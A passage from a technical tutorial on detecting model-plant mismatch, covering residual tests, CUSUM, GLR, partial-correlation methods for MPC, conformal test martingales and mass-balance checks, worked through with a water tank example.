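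It is therefore worth computing several statistics from the same residuals, because each points to different causes.

| Pattern | Check | Causes to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Bias: the mean differs from zero | Mean over a window | Changed plant parameter, steady unmeasured disturbance, wrong meter scale |
| Excess variance: large errors of both signs | Summed NIS above its upper limit | Noisier sensor, stronger random disturbances, Q or R set too low |
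| Too little variance | Summed NIS below its lower limit | Q or R set too high, discarded outliers |
| Correlation between successive residuals | Correlation at a lag of one or more samples | Missing dynamics, disturbances that last several samples, wrong filter gain |

The simplest correlation test uses

r₁ = Σ νₙνₙ₋₁ / Σ νₙ².

For N independent residuals with mean zero, r₁ falls within ±1.96/√N about 95% of the time, or ±0.20 for 100 samples. The clog would raise r₁ to about 0.5, because every residual would contain the same 5 mm. But statistical software often subtracts the mean before computing r₁, which removes the clog's entire contribution and returns r₁ to about zero.

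We expect no correlation because a correct model has already used any information past data contain about the next reading. *An Adaptive Kalman Filter that Learns the Coloring Dynamics* (2026) proves a version of this for linear plants whose sensor noise is independent from sample to sample. In these plants, the innovations are uncorrelated over time if and only if the disturbances acting on the plant are. Correlated innovations therefore suggest that the disturbances have their own dynamics, such as the pulsing of a pump on the tank, which the model should include.

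A filter can fail a correlation test and still produce accurate estimates. *Extended Kalman Filter-Based State Estimation for a Nine-Compartment Nonlinear Epidemic Model* (2026) tested a filter on simulated data modelled on Italy's third wave of COVID-19. The innovations for vaccinations were clearly correlated, which the paper attributes to its interpolation of daily inputs, but the effect on accuracy was negligible. With enough data, a correlation test can detect flaws that are too small to matter, so engineers also need to check how large the correlated part is.

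### Why persistence matters more than size

About a third of the tank's normal residuals are at least 5 mm in size, but an average of at least 5 mm over 20 samples, in either direction, would occur by chance in roughly one window in 130,000. Random errors tend to cancel while a bias adds up, so over n samples the bias grows by a factor of √n relative to the noise. A single residual of 20 mm could come from a splash at the sensor and have nothing to do with the outlet.

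A simple way to require persistence is to raise an alarm only after several consecutive residuals exceed a limit. *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) estimates that if innovations are independent and each exceeds the limit with probability α, requiring K in a row reduces the false-alarm rate to about αᴷ and adds at least K − 1 samples of delay.

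On the tank, requiring two consecutive residuals beyond 10 mm instead of one increases the normal run length from 22 samples to about 505, but it also increases the expected delay in detecting the clog from six samples to 45. This is hardly better than a single limit of 15 mm, which gives a run length of 370 samples and a delay of 44. The two-residual rule does not account for how far each residual exceeds the limit, and one residual inside the limit resets the count.

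### Cumulative sums

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps more of this information. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954. Let z be the residual divided by its standard deviation. The two-sided version keeps one sum for upward shifts and another for downward ones, both starting from zero:

C⁺ₙ = max(0, C⁺ₙ₋₁ + zₙ − k)

C⁻ₙ = max(0, C⁻ₙ₋₁ − zₙ − k)

The monitor raises an alarm when either sum exceeds a threshold h. It subtracts the allowance k at each step so that the sums drift back toward zero when the residuals contain only ordinary noise. A common choice is k = 0.5 and h = 5, or 2.5 mm and 25 mm for the tank.

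In the following example, the outlet clogs just after the second sample.

| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual (mm) | 3 | −4 | 7 | 2 | 9 | −1 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 11 |
| C⁺ | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 5.2 |

No residual comes near 15 mm, but the sum passes 5 at the tenth sample. The sum was last zero at sample 2, which also gives a rough estimate of when the change happened.

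The choice of k follows from the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a residual z is after a shift with how probable it is before. For Gaussian residuals and a shift of δ standard deviations, the logarithm of this ratio is δ(z − δ/2). Subtracting k = δ/2 therefore makes each step of the sum proportional to the evidence for the shift. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) gives this as the best allowance for a shift of that size. A smaller allowance suits smaller shifts but slows the response to large ones. Gary Lorden showed that, for independent samples and known distributions, CUSUM minimizes the worst-case mean delay for a given bound on false alarms. *Sequential analysis in a continuous spin-noise quantum sensor* (2025) applies this result to physical measurements.

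A formula due to David Siegmund approximates the average run length of one of the two sums:

ARL ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²), where Δ = (mean of z) − k and b = h + 1.166.

In normal operation, Δ is −0.5 for both sums. With h = 5, each sum gives a false alarm about every 938 samples, so the pair gives one about every 469. After the clog, Δ is 0.5 for the upper sum, and the detection delay is 10.3 samples. JMP, a maker of statistics software, lists more exact values of 465 samples between false alarms for the pair and 10.4 samples for the delay. The single 15 mm limit takes 44 samples to detect the same clog.

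The table shows what fewer false alarms would cost. It uses Siegmund's formula for the two higher CUSUM thresholds.

| Rule | Samples per false alarm | Time per false alarm | Mean delay for the clog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single limit, 15 mm | 370 | 1 hour | 44 samples (7 min) |
| Single limit, 19.4 mm | 9,600 | 27 hours | 500 samples (84 min) |
| CUSUM, h = 5 | 465 | 1.3 hours | 10 samples (1.7 min) |
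| CUSUM, h = 8 | 9,600 | 27 hours | 16 samples (2.7 min) |
| CUSUM, h = 10 | 71,000 | 8 days | 20 samples (3.4 min) |

Reducing false alarms from one an hour to about one a day adds one minute of delay with CUSUM, but well over an hour with a single limit. Each unit added to h makes false alarms nearly three times as rare and adds only two samples of delay. For a clog half as severe, JMP's figures for the delay are 38 samples for CUSUM with h = 5 and 155 for the 15 mm limit. CUSUM loses this advantage for large shifts. The closed outlet exceeds every threshold in the table at its first sample. For a shift of three standard deviations, the 15 mm limit is slightly faster than CUSUM, and running both takes little computation.

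These figures assume that the sums start from zero when the fault occurs. After a restart, when an old fault may still be present, some engineers start both sums at h/2 instead. SigmaXL, another software maker, calculates that this cuts the delay from 10.4 to 6.4 samples and the normal run length from 465 to 430.

The figures also assume that the residuals are independent and their standard deviation is known. If the tank's noise were 10% greater than assumed, false alarms would occur about every 210 samples, more than twice as often. Positive correlation between residuals also makes false alarms more frequent, so it is again safer to set the threshold using replayed recordings.

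### Estimating the size and time of a change

CUSUM needs a target shift in advance. The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) test instead estimates the shift from the data. For every possible starting time j in a recent window, it takes the mean residual since j as the best estimate of the bias and calculates how much better that bias explains the data than no bias does. For one output, the statistic at sample k is

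G = maxⱼ (νⱼ + … + νₖ)² / (nS), where n = k − j + 1.

The value of j that gives the maximum is the estimated time of the change. In the example above, the maximum at sample 10 is 10.6, for a change starting at sample 3, which is when the change did start. The mean since then is 5.75 mm, which corresponds to a 2.9% loss of outflow (the true value is 2.5%). Engineers can use an estimate like this later, when they decide whether the model needs a refit.

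Searching over many starting times takes more computation and makes the threshold less obvious. For a fixed j, the statistic has a chi-squared distribution, but the maximum over many starting times is larger. In *Fault Detection under Uncertainty*, Martín Gómez, Greś and colleagues (2026) searched 50 starting times at each sample on a simulated wind farm. Because the 50 spans overlap so much, the team estimated that they were equivalent to fewer than two independent tests, and used that estimate to correct the threshold.

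The GLR test can also look for a change in a particular physical parameter instead of a constant bias. Münster and colleagues tested this on a simulated chain of six masses connected by springs, with 800 samples per run and a threshold set for false alarms in 5% of runs. When they weakened three springs at once under ordinary loads, the test detected a 5% loss of stiffness in every run, usually in less than a second. It detected a 0.5% loss in 62% of runs when the fault began early and 36% when it began late. When only one spring lost 0.5% and the test was not set up for that specific spring, the rates fell to 15% and 10%, not far above the 5% false-alarm rate.

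The small fault was hard to detect partly because ordinary loads did not move the masses in ways that would reveal it. A plant operating with little disturbance can therefore have small residuals even though its model has become wrong. Adding small, carefully designed forces raised detection of the three-spring fault to 99% or more.

### What feedback conceals

The tank has had no level controller so far, so the clog raised its level to 1.05 m. Now suppose a controller with integral action adjusts the inflow to hold the level at 1.00 m. Integral action means the controller keeps adjusting as long as any deviation remains. After the clog, the controller lowers the inflow until the inflow equals the reduced outflow.

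| | Before the clog | After the controller has settled |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 1.00 m | 1.00 m |
| Inflow | 0.0200 | 0.0195 |
| Outflow predicted by the networks | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |
| Predicted next level | 1.000 m | 0.995 m |
| Mean residual | 0 mm | 5 mm |

Someone watching the level sees a short rise and then nothing unusual, and the inflow is well within its normal range. The residual is still 5 mm at every sample, because the prediction accounts for the lower inflow and the level does not fall as predicted.

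Some controllers remove this signal as well. Model predictive control (MPC) repeatedly uses a plant model to predict future outputs and chooses the inputs with the best predicted result. To reach the target despite an imperfect model, many versions add an estimated disturbance to the model and update that estimate from the prediction errors. *Model-plant mismatch learning offset-free model predictive control* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard design. When this design has one disturbance estimate per measured output, the steady-state prediction error is zero, whatever the mismatch.

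Suppose the tank's predictor adds a correction to its predictions and changes that correction by 10% of each residual. After the clog, the mean residual shrinks from 5 mm to 4.5 mm, then 4.05 mm, and so on, falling below the CUSUM's allowance of 2.5 mm after seven samples. By then the sum has risen by only about 1.7 on average, far short of the alarm threshold of 5, so the monitor would usually miss the clog. The correction, however, moves toward 5 mm and stays there. To avoid missing the clog, a monitor can track the correction or run the original model in parallel without one.

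*Data-Driven Dead-Zone Compensation via Projection in Predictive Control Setting* (2026) recommends the second approach for the related problem of measuring a dead zone, a range of commands to which an actuator does not respond. A predictor that works with changes in input and output loses all trace of a constant mismatch once the plant settles, because the changes are then zero. The paper therefore uses a predictor based on absolute values, whose error persists.

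### Model–plant mismatch in industrial predictive control

Refineries and chemical plants widely use model predictive control (MPC), and for them the gap between model and plant is a maintenance problem. *Model Life Extension for Continuous Process* (Kono and Koizumi, 2023) lists causes of this gap such as changes in raw materials, worn equipment and new operating conditions. Engineers usually correct the model by deliberately disturbing the inputs and fitting it again, which interrupts normal production. If they know which part of the model is wrong, they may need to disturb only a few inputs.

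An MPC model has a separate part, or channel, for the effect of each input on each output. If one channel is wrong, the residual of its output should correlate with its input. But the controller calculates all its inputs from the same errors, so they tend to move together, and a residual can correlate with an input whose channel is fine. Badwe, Shah and colleagues (2008), in *Model-Plant Mismatch Detection in MPC Applications using Partial Correlation Analysis*, deal with this in three steps:

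1. Keep only the part of each input's movement that changes in the setpoints (the targets for the outputs) can explain. This removes the controller's reactions to unmeasured disturbances.
2. Remove from that part, and from the residual, whatever the other inputs can explain.
3. Correlate what is left of the two.

In a simulation with three inputs and three outputs, the model's gain was set too low in two channels. The partial correlations for those channels were 0.38 and 0.40, and no other exceeded 0.08 in magnitude. The strongest ordinary correlation, −0.88, was for a channel with no error.

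They then analyzed 2,000 data points from a kerosene unit at Suncor Energy's plant in Fort McMurray, Alberta, where control had deteriorated since late 2006. Ordinary correlation flagged many channels, but partial correlation flagged only two: the effect of the reboiler's outlet temperature on a pressure valve, and the effect of the reflux flow on a level valve. Another group had independently fitted new models to the same data and found large changes in the same two channels, where the old model had the wrong sign.

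This is good evidence that residuals can locate a fault in a working plant, though it comes from one unit whose model was badly wrong. A low partial correlation is weaker evidence, because serious mismatch can still exist, as *Detection of Significant Model-Plant Mismatch Using Stepwise Method for Model-Based Control* points out.

The method also needs setpoint changes, so whether it is usable depends on the plant. Without these changes, the inputs move only when the controller responds to the residuals, and the correlation reflects the controller rather than the mismatch. Badwe and colleagues expect enough changes in practice because a higher-level optimizer regularly recalculates the setpoints. But Kono and Koizumi, who work on plants that run around the clock, describe setpoints that stay constant for several months.

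*Model-Plant Mismatch Detection with Support Vector Machines* (Lu, Gopaluni and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that doesn't need setpoint changes. It repeatedly estimates a plant model and a separate noise model from two-hour windows of routine data. A classifier learns the normal spread of the estimates from an early period and flags later ones outside it. In a 15-hour simulation of a paper machine with constant setpoints, the researchers changed the noise after 7 hours and doubled the plant's gain after 11. Only the doubled gain set off the plant alarm.

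Distinguishing changes in the plant from changes in the noise matters because refitting the plant model would not correct for a change in the noise. However, the method is slow because it raises an alarm only when at least 95% of the estimates over two hours look wrong. It also needs data that are informative without deliberate disturbances, which is more likely if the controller is nonlinear or the plant has long delays.

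Even a confirmed mismatch may do no harm, since predictions can become less accurate without any loss of control performance, as *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* (Mallick, Boca de Giuli and colleagues, 2026) notes. The paper instead monitors performance measures, such as operating cost and the margin to safety limits, and suggests waiting for a persistent breach before changing the controller. This argument is weaker for a safety monitor, because a controller may perform well with a wrong model until the plant approaches a constraint, when its safety margin depends on the prediction.

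### Missing outcomes, inflated noise and disturbances

Residuals need a measured outcome, so they reveal an error only after the model has made it. With the outlet closed, the first large residual appears after 10 s, which leaves 15 s before the tank overflows. Lost measurements add to the delay. In the multi-robot study, outages of tens of samples delayed detection substantially because the filter's uncertainty grew so much that its monitor stopped declaring new faults.

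A noise model with too much variance can make a fault look like normal operation. If someone set the tank's standard deviation to 10 mm instead of 5 to stop false alarms, the CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 would take about 125 samples to detect the clog instead of 10. The NIS summed over 20 samples would average 5 in normal operation, which should arouse suspicion because it is below the lower limit of 9.6. After the clog it would average 10, just inside the accepted range, so the fault would make the filter appear better tuned.

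The wind-farm study shows why engineers inflate the noise variance anyway. If the team's model and assumptions had been exact, the GLR statistic for a fixed starting time would have averaged at most eight, one for each measured output. For the filter whose results the study reports more fully, it averaged between 166 and 254 on fault-free data, depending on the turbine, even though the team had already added variance to the pitch and torque channels to allow for effects missing from its simple model. The team also set a cautious threshold from fault-free data, applying the highest value for any turbine to the whole farm.

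False alarms fell to about 0.08%, but the monitor missed three of nine faults, all involving a sensor reading that was off by 5% or 10%. Martín Gómez and colleagues could not determine how much each precaution contributed and conclude that the monitor should not be used alone in a safety-critical role. An earlier detector, using a CUSUM on residuals designed for the pitch system, had caught one of the missed faults about 12 s after it began.

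Unmeasured disturbances can produce the same residuals as a changed plant. The level would again come out 5 mm above the prediction if rain or a leaking pipe added 0.0005 cubic metres per second to the tank, or if the inflow meter read 2.5% too low. *Adaptive Nonlinear Control with Online Identification and Receding-Horizon Optimization* (2026) adds errors in the state estimate and actuator limits as possible causes. It uses the one-step error as a first check that takes little computation. A second stage tests whether the errors persist, whether they are correlated, whether the inputs varied enough to be informative, and whether a trial change to the parameters improves predictions on other data.

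On the tank, that last comparison would take more than an hour. The clog's effect grows with the square root of the level, from 4.5 mm at 0.8 m to 5.5 mm at 1.2 m, while the leak adds 5 mm at any level. With 5 mm of noise, the difference reaches two standard deviations only after about 200 samples at each of the two levels. A water-balance check with the outflow meter, which the model does not use, could separate the two causes much sooner.

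## Coverage checks and conformal martingales: testing the stated uncertainty

The most direct test of an uncertainty estimate is to count how often outcomes fall outside the stated interval. This requires no model of the noise and works even if the interval's width changes from one sample to the next.

### Counting misses

If a 90% interval is calibrated and its misses are independent, the number of misses in n samples follows a binomial distribution with mean 0.1n and standard deviation √(0.09n). For a window of 50 samples from the tank, the mean is 5 misses and the standard deviation is 2.1. Ten or more misses occur by chance in 2.4% of windows, so ten is a reasonable threshold. The partial clog reduces coverage to 74%, which raises the expected number of misses to 13, and 88% of full windows after the clog contain at least ten.

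Counting misses above and below the interval separately works better. Each side should average 2.5 misses in 50 samples, and an alarm at seven on either side gives the same false-alarm rate of 2.4%. Nearly all the misses that the clog causes are above the interval, so the detection rate rises to 99%. A test on the mean residual does equally well with only 20 samples because it uses the size of each error, whereas misses of 1 mm and 190 mm add equally to a count. When the outlet closes, the tank overflows after two misses, far too few to trigger the count's alarm.

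Too few misses suggest that the intervals are too wide and the controller is keeping more margin than it needs. A window of 50 samples has one miss or none by chance only 3.4% of the time.

The tank produces about 173 windows a day, each with 50 samples, so a 2.4% false-alarm rate per window means about four false alarms a day. Continuous monitoring needs a test that limits the chance of a false alarm no matter how often someone checks the result. Conformal martingales do this using a measure of how unusual each outcome is.

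### Conformal prediction and the p-value

Conformal prediction turns any model's predictions into intervals with known coverage. For a 90% interval on the tank, the steps could be:

1. Set aside 99 samples of normal operation that played no part in training.
2. Give each one a nonconformity score, such as the absolute size of the prediction error.
3. Take the 90th smallest score as the half-width of the interval around each new prediction.

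If the new sample comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks when ranked with the 99 scores. It therefore exceeds the 90th smallest of the 99 with probability 10/100. This holds without Gaussian noise or an accurate model, provided the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Even a slow drift breaks this assumption.

The 90% coverage is an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, point out that this average offers limited reassurance to someone relying on one particular set. With 99 calibration scores, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points. Counting misses for long enough can therefore reveal a discrepancy present since calibration.

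The conformal p-value expresses the same comparison as a number:

p = (number of calibration scores at least as large as the new score + 1) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of calibration scores. If four of the 99 scores are at least as large as the new one, p is 0.05. In normal operation, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, apart from rounding, which a random tie-break removes. An outcome falls outside the 90% interval when p is 0.1 or less, but the p-value also shows how extreme it was.

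The score can also keep the sign of the error. If the score is the measured level minus the predicted level, small p-values mean unusually high levels, and p-values near 1 mean unusually low ones. The tank examples below use this signed score.

### Evidence as a bettor's wealth

Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, accumulate p-values with the help of an imaginary bettor who starts with a wealth of 1. Before each p-value arrives, the bettor chooses e as −1, 0 or 1, using only earlier p-values. The new p-value then multiplies the wealth by

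1 + e(p − 0.5).

Choosing −1 pays off if p is small, 1 pays off if p is large, and 0 means no bet. In normal operation p averages 0.5, so the multiplier averages 1 whatever the choice, and the game is fair. The wealth after n samples is the product of all the multipliers:

Sₙ = [1 + e₁(p₁ − 0.5)] × [1 + e₂(p₂ − 0.5)] × … × [1 + eₙ(pₙ − 0.5)].

This is a conformal test martingale. A martingale is a random process whose expected next value equals its present value.

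By Ville's inequality, if there is no shift, the chance that the wealth ever reaches c is at most 1/c. To see why, suppose the bettor stops on reaching c. Stopping cannot make a fair game profitable, so the average wealth is still at most 1. If the chance of reaching c were greater than 1/c, those wins alone would push the average above 1. A monitor that raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, even if it runs forever.

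With e = −1, a p-value of 0.05 multiplies the wealth by 1.45. Twelve in a row bring it to 86, and a thirteenth brings it to 125, past the threshold of 100. But the bettor doesn't know in advance which way the p-values will move. Vovk and colleagues therefore split the initial wealth equally among the three choices of e and redistribute 1% of the total at each step. With this strategy, which they call the Simple Jumper, the wealth passes 100 after 16 samples with the same p-value.

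After the tank's partial clog, the residuals average one standard deviation too high, and the mean p-value falls to 0.24. A martingale started at that moment with e = −1 passes 100 after about 23 samples. The CUSUM with h = 8 takes 16 samples, but it gives a false alarm about once a day, and even that rate assumes Gaussian residuals with a known standard deviation.

The martingale is much too slow for the closed outlet. The multiplier cannot exceed 1.5, so reaching 100 takes at least 12 samples, or two minutes, but the tank overflows after 25 s. Bets that increase the wealth more for extreme p-values are faster. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe one such bet, the power martingale, which with one common setting multiplies the wealth by 0.5/√p. With 999 calibration scores, p can fall to about 0.001, and two such values are enough to reach 100. That still leaves only 5 s before the overflow,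 whereas a simple limit on the error raises the alarm at the first sample.

The choice of score can matter more than the bet. In one test, Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wine and then gave them red wine. With a random forest, the martingale reached 100 after a median of 70 red wines using signed errors and 222 using absolute errors. With another model and absolute errors, it took a median of 720 wines, and at least a quarter of the runs never raised an alarm. A score that used only the distance to the nearest training input was fastest, at 29 wines, but it would also raise alarms about unfamiliar inputs that the model handles well.

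### Allowing for mild covariate shift

A standard martingale can raise an alarm about a harmless change. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, and begins to receive data from more young adults. Young adults are common in the training data and their risk is easier to predict, so the model remains reliable. But its errors get smaller, so the p-values are no longer uniform and a standard martingale can grow.

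WATCH, their monitoring method, avoids such alarms by weighting the calibration scores. Each score's weight is proportional to g(x)/f(x), where g(x) is how common its input x is now and f(x) is how common x was during calibration. Suppose the tank's errors were larger at high levels, half the calibration scores came from high levels, and the level is now high 80% of the time. The high-level scores get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and the others 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Suppose also that 10% of the high-level scores, and none of the others, are at least as large as a new error. The new error's ordinary p-value is 0.05, but its weighted p-value is 0.08, because large errors are now more common for a harmless reason.

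Since nobody knows these ratios in advance, WATCH estimates them with a classifier that learns to tell calibration inputs from live ones. It starts doing so only when a second martingale, which uses the inputs alone, exceeds a threshold. The score for that martingale is the distance to the nearest training input. Together, the two martingales suggest what has changed:

| Martingale on inputs alone | Weighted martingale | Likely cause |
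|---|---|---|
| Grows | Stays low | Mild covariate shift, which the weights correct |
| Grows | Raises an alarm | Covariate shift too extreme to correct |
| Stays low | Raises an alarm | Concept shift |

Weights can correct only for inputs that occur in the calibration data. Reweighting scores from 0.8 to 1.2 m gives no information about the tank's errors at 1.39 m, so if the networks extrapolate badly, the inflow rise belongs in the table's second row.

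The diagnosis is less reliable for a plant than for patient records, because a change in a plant's dynamics also changes its inputs. The 2.5% clog leaves the level at an ordinary 1.05 m, and the table correctly indicates concept shift. A 10% clog would raise the level to 1.23 m, outside the training range. Both martingales would then grow, and the table would incorrectly indicate an extreme covariate shift.

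### How well WATCH performed

Prinster and colleagues measured detection delays for concept shifts in three datasets, on medical spending, bike rentals and superconducting materials. They compared WATCH with standard martingales and with a method that tracks the rate of misses, from Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas's *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021). All three methods had a false-alarm limit of 1% over an unlimited run. The table gives the mean delay in samples over 200 runs, with the rate of misses measured on standard conformal intervals.

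| Dataset | WATCH | Standard martingale | Tracking misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 475 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 192 | 608 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 813 |

Both martingales detected the shift at least three times as fast as tracking misses did, probably in part because a count of misses discards the size of each error. The advantage was much smaller when the methods only had to keep the average run length in normal operation at 20,000 samples. On bike rentals, a version of WATCH for this weaker requirement took 156 samples, compared with 154 for the fastest version of tracking misses.

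The weights prevented unnecessary alarms but did not speed up detection. During a harmless covariate shift in the medical data, coverage of the standard intervals rose above 90%, and the standard martingale still raised an alarm. WATCH narrowed its intervals, kept coverage on target and stayed below the alarm threshold. Another test used brightened photographs from CIFAR-10. When the change was slight and more than half the images were unaltered, only the standard martingale raised an alarm. When the change was severe and affected 70% of the images, both did.

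A later version of the paper corrects its theory. Ville's inequality requires each p-value to be independent of the earlier ones, and the original proof that weighted p-values meet this requirement was wrong. Prinster and colleagues found the error while using Claude Opus 5, an AI model from Anthropic, to review the theory. They give a counterexample with three observations, in which each p-value is uniform but the third depends on the second.

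The corrected theorem adds an assumption called bag sufficiency. This assumption allows a new observation to depend on which values occurred earlier, but not on their order. Independent samples satisfy it, so the correction does not affect the experiments. The tank's levels violate it because the next level depends on which level came last.

### Contamination of the reference pool

In the standard method, each new score joins the pool against which later scores are ranked, which keeps successive p-values independent in normal operation. After a shift, however, the pool fills with scores from the new conditions, and these gradually come to look normal. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) splits the p-value into two parts that show this exactly. With T scores from before the change and ℓ from after it, including the new one,

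p = (T × a + ℓ × b) / (T + ℓ),

where a is the share of old scores at least as large as the new one, and b is the same share among scores from after the change. For the tank's clog, a averages 0.24 and b averages 0.5. If the pool starts with 100 normal scores, the mean p-value rises from 0.24 just after the clog to 0.37 after 100 samples and 0.47 after 900. By then there is almost nothing left to bet on, although the outlet is still clogged.

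The problem is worst when a shift comes early. Podkopaev and Ramdas showed that if a harmful shift is present from the first sample and the pool contains no older data, the martingale does not grow. When the shift came soon after the start, only a small fraction of their martingales detected it, even though the shift reduced classification accuracy by more than 10%.

The obvious remedy is to compare every new score with a fixed set of normal ones, but this breaks the guarantee. If the fixed scores happen to be slightly low, new scores will look slightly high forever, and a bettor can get rich from that error without any shift. Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, therefore subtract a penalty from each bet:

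1 + η(p − 0.5) − |η|ε, with ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

Here η is the size and direction of the bet, n is the number of reference scores, and δ is the accepted risk that the reference set is worse than the penalty allows for. With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 reference scores, ε is 0.043, so wealth grows only if the average p-value differs from 0.5 by more than 0.043. The clog's difference of 0.26 is well above this. With 100 scores, ε rises to 0.14.

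*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) replaces the penalty with an exact calculation. The n reference scores divide the number line into n + 1 gaps. Without a shift, the t-th live score falls into a particular gap with probability (1 + N)/(n + t), where N is the number of earlier live scores in that gap. The probability rises with N because a gap that already holds many scores is probably wide. In nine simulated settings, betting against these probabilities took 10% to 23% fewer observations to detect 80% of shifts than the method of Shaer and colleagues.

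Their experiments also show a weakness of bets on the mean p-value. When errors grow equally in both directions, signed scores still give p-values with a mean of 0.5, so these bets detected almost none of the shifts within 1,000 observations. A bet on the p-values' distance from 0.5 detected nearly all of them.

A small reference set also limits how often any such method can detect a shift. Kuang and Xia prove an upper bound for methods that assume nothing about the distribution. With 100 reference scores and a 5% false-alarm limit, no such method can detect a Gaussian shift of 0.1 standard deviations more than 26% of the time, however long it runs.

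### Evidence lost in quiet periods

In a fair game, the average wealth stays at 1, but the typical bettor loses money. Someone who bets e = −1 at every normal sample typically loses 4.4% of their wealth each time, which leaves about 0.01 after 100 samples. If the clog occurs then, the bettor needs about 21 samples to get back to 1. The Simple Jumper loses less because part of its wealth is not at stake, but its wealth still declines.

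Vovk and colleagues suggest applying a CUSUM to the martingale, which raises an alarm when the wealth has grown by a factor of c since its lowest point. This no longer limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but it does limit how often false alarms occur, because the average run length in normal operation is at least c.

*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, October 2026) presents a remedy that keeps the stronger guarantee. The method uses a fixed reference set with Shaer and colleagues' penalty and divides the initial wealth into shares, one for every possible starting time. Each share is held back until its starting time and then bet, so the one that starts just after the shift has lost nothing beforehand. Later shares are smaller, but they shrink slowly enough that the detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the time before the shift.

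In simulations with a shift of one standard deviation, the median detection delay of Shaer and colleagues' method was 24 samples when the shift was immediate and 216 when it followed 4,000 normal samples. After 4,000 normal samples, the new method detected 90% of shifts within 72 samples, compared with 245 for Shaer and colleagues' method. In another test, corrupted photographs followed 8,000 clean ones. With 1,000 reference images, the median delay was 51 images for the new method and 245 for the older one.

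Liu and colleagues also prove that some growth is unavoidable for any method that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. For a plant that runs for years and can tolerate occasional false alarms, limiting how often they occur may therefore be better. The new method also needs memory that grows with the square of the running time, a serious drawback for a small controller.

### Martingales in control systems

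Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested a martingale on a simulated car with automatic emergency braking. A neural network estimates the distance to a stopped car from camera images, and a learned controller applies the brakes. The network trained on light rain, up to 20 on a scale of 100. In one episode with heavier rain, its error reached almost 11 m and the cars collided.

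The monitor uses an autoencoder to generate several slightly different reconstructions of each image. The software converts the reconstruction errors into p-values and combines these into one martingale value per image. A CUSUM then sums the logarithms of the martingale values over time, less an allowance, so a single odd image, such as one of a passing traffic sign, is less likely to set off an alarm.

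With ten reconstructions per image, the monitor detected heavier rain in all 92 episodes that contained it and raised no false alarm in the other 108. The mean delay was about 19 images, or 0.9 s, during which a car at the initial speed travels about 25 m. Cai and Koutsoukos chose the thresholds by a search and mention no separate episodes for that search, so the error rates may be higher on new episodes. They also stopped each simulation at the alarm, so the results don't show whether the car could still have braked in time.

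In a second experiment, lines painted on the road misled a self-driving controller. The monitor raised an alarm in all 105 episodes, but the car crashed in only 69 of them.

Successive camera images are not exchangeable, and Cai and Koutsoukos warn that an ordinary martingale would keep growing even in familiar conditions. In another version of their monitor, they therefore restart the calculation over a short sliding window, assuming that images arrive much faster than the scene changes. The p-values in the window may still depend on one another, so Ville's inequality can't be relied on for the false-alarm rate, which has to come from tests. The tank's levels are not exchangeable either. An unusual but normal level can last two minutes, long enough to produce 13 p-values near 0.05. The tank's one-step residuals avoid this problem.

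### Late and missing outcomes

If a steel plant makes 50 batches a day and the strength test takes two days, 100 batches leave the line between a distribution shift and the first test result that reflects it. This delay stays the same even if the martingale needs fewer results to detect the shift.

When outcomes never arrive, only scores based on the input are available. Liu and colleagues note that labels usually come late or not at all, and they used the classifier's uncertainty about each photograph as the score. Like any check based only on inputs, this score cannot detect a pure concept shift.

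Outcomes that arrive for only some samples can also mislead. If a laboratory tests mainly the parts that look suspicious, the prediction errors on those parts will tend to be larger than those in the calibration set, and the martingale's wealth will grow even without a shift. Choosing the parts at random avoids this.

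## Physics violations: checking conservation laws and physical limits

Checks based on physical laws need neither a calibration set nor a laboratory result. Engineers can test whether measurements satisfy a balance of mass, energy, charge or momentum. They can also substitute a learned model's output into the equations it should satisfy, and compare individual values with limits that no real plant could exceed.

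### Balances between measurements

A balance residual is the part of a change in some stored quantity that the measured flows do not explain. For the tank over 10 s, it is

unexplained volume = base area × change in level − 10 × (metered inflow − metered outflow).

Suppose each flow meter has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.0001 cubic metres per second, about 0.5% of the normal flow. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the unexplained volume has a standard deviation of 10 × √(0.0001² + 0.0001²) = 0.0014 cubic metres, or 1.4 litres.

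This treats the level readings as exact, although the model's predictions scatter by 5 mm, or 5 litres. The scatter does not affect the balance if it comes from real fluctuations in outflow, because the outflow meter records them. The prediction errors are independent, which suggests that the fluctuations are real, since a wrong level reading would push the next prediction error in the opposite direction. Level readings with errors of 1 mm would raise the standard deviation of the balance to 2 litres.

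The table shows the first 10 s after each change, without noise. The last row shows the leak into the tank that produced the same prediction errors as the clog.

| Situation | Metered inflow | Metered outflow | Change in stored water | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 200 litres | 200 litres | 0 | 0 |
| Partial clog | 200 litres | 195 litres | 5 litres | 0 |
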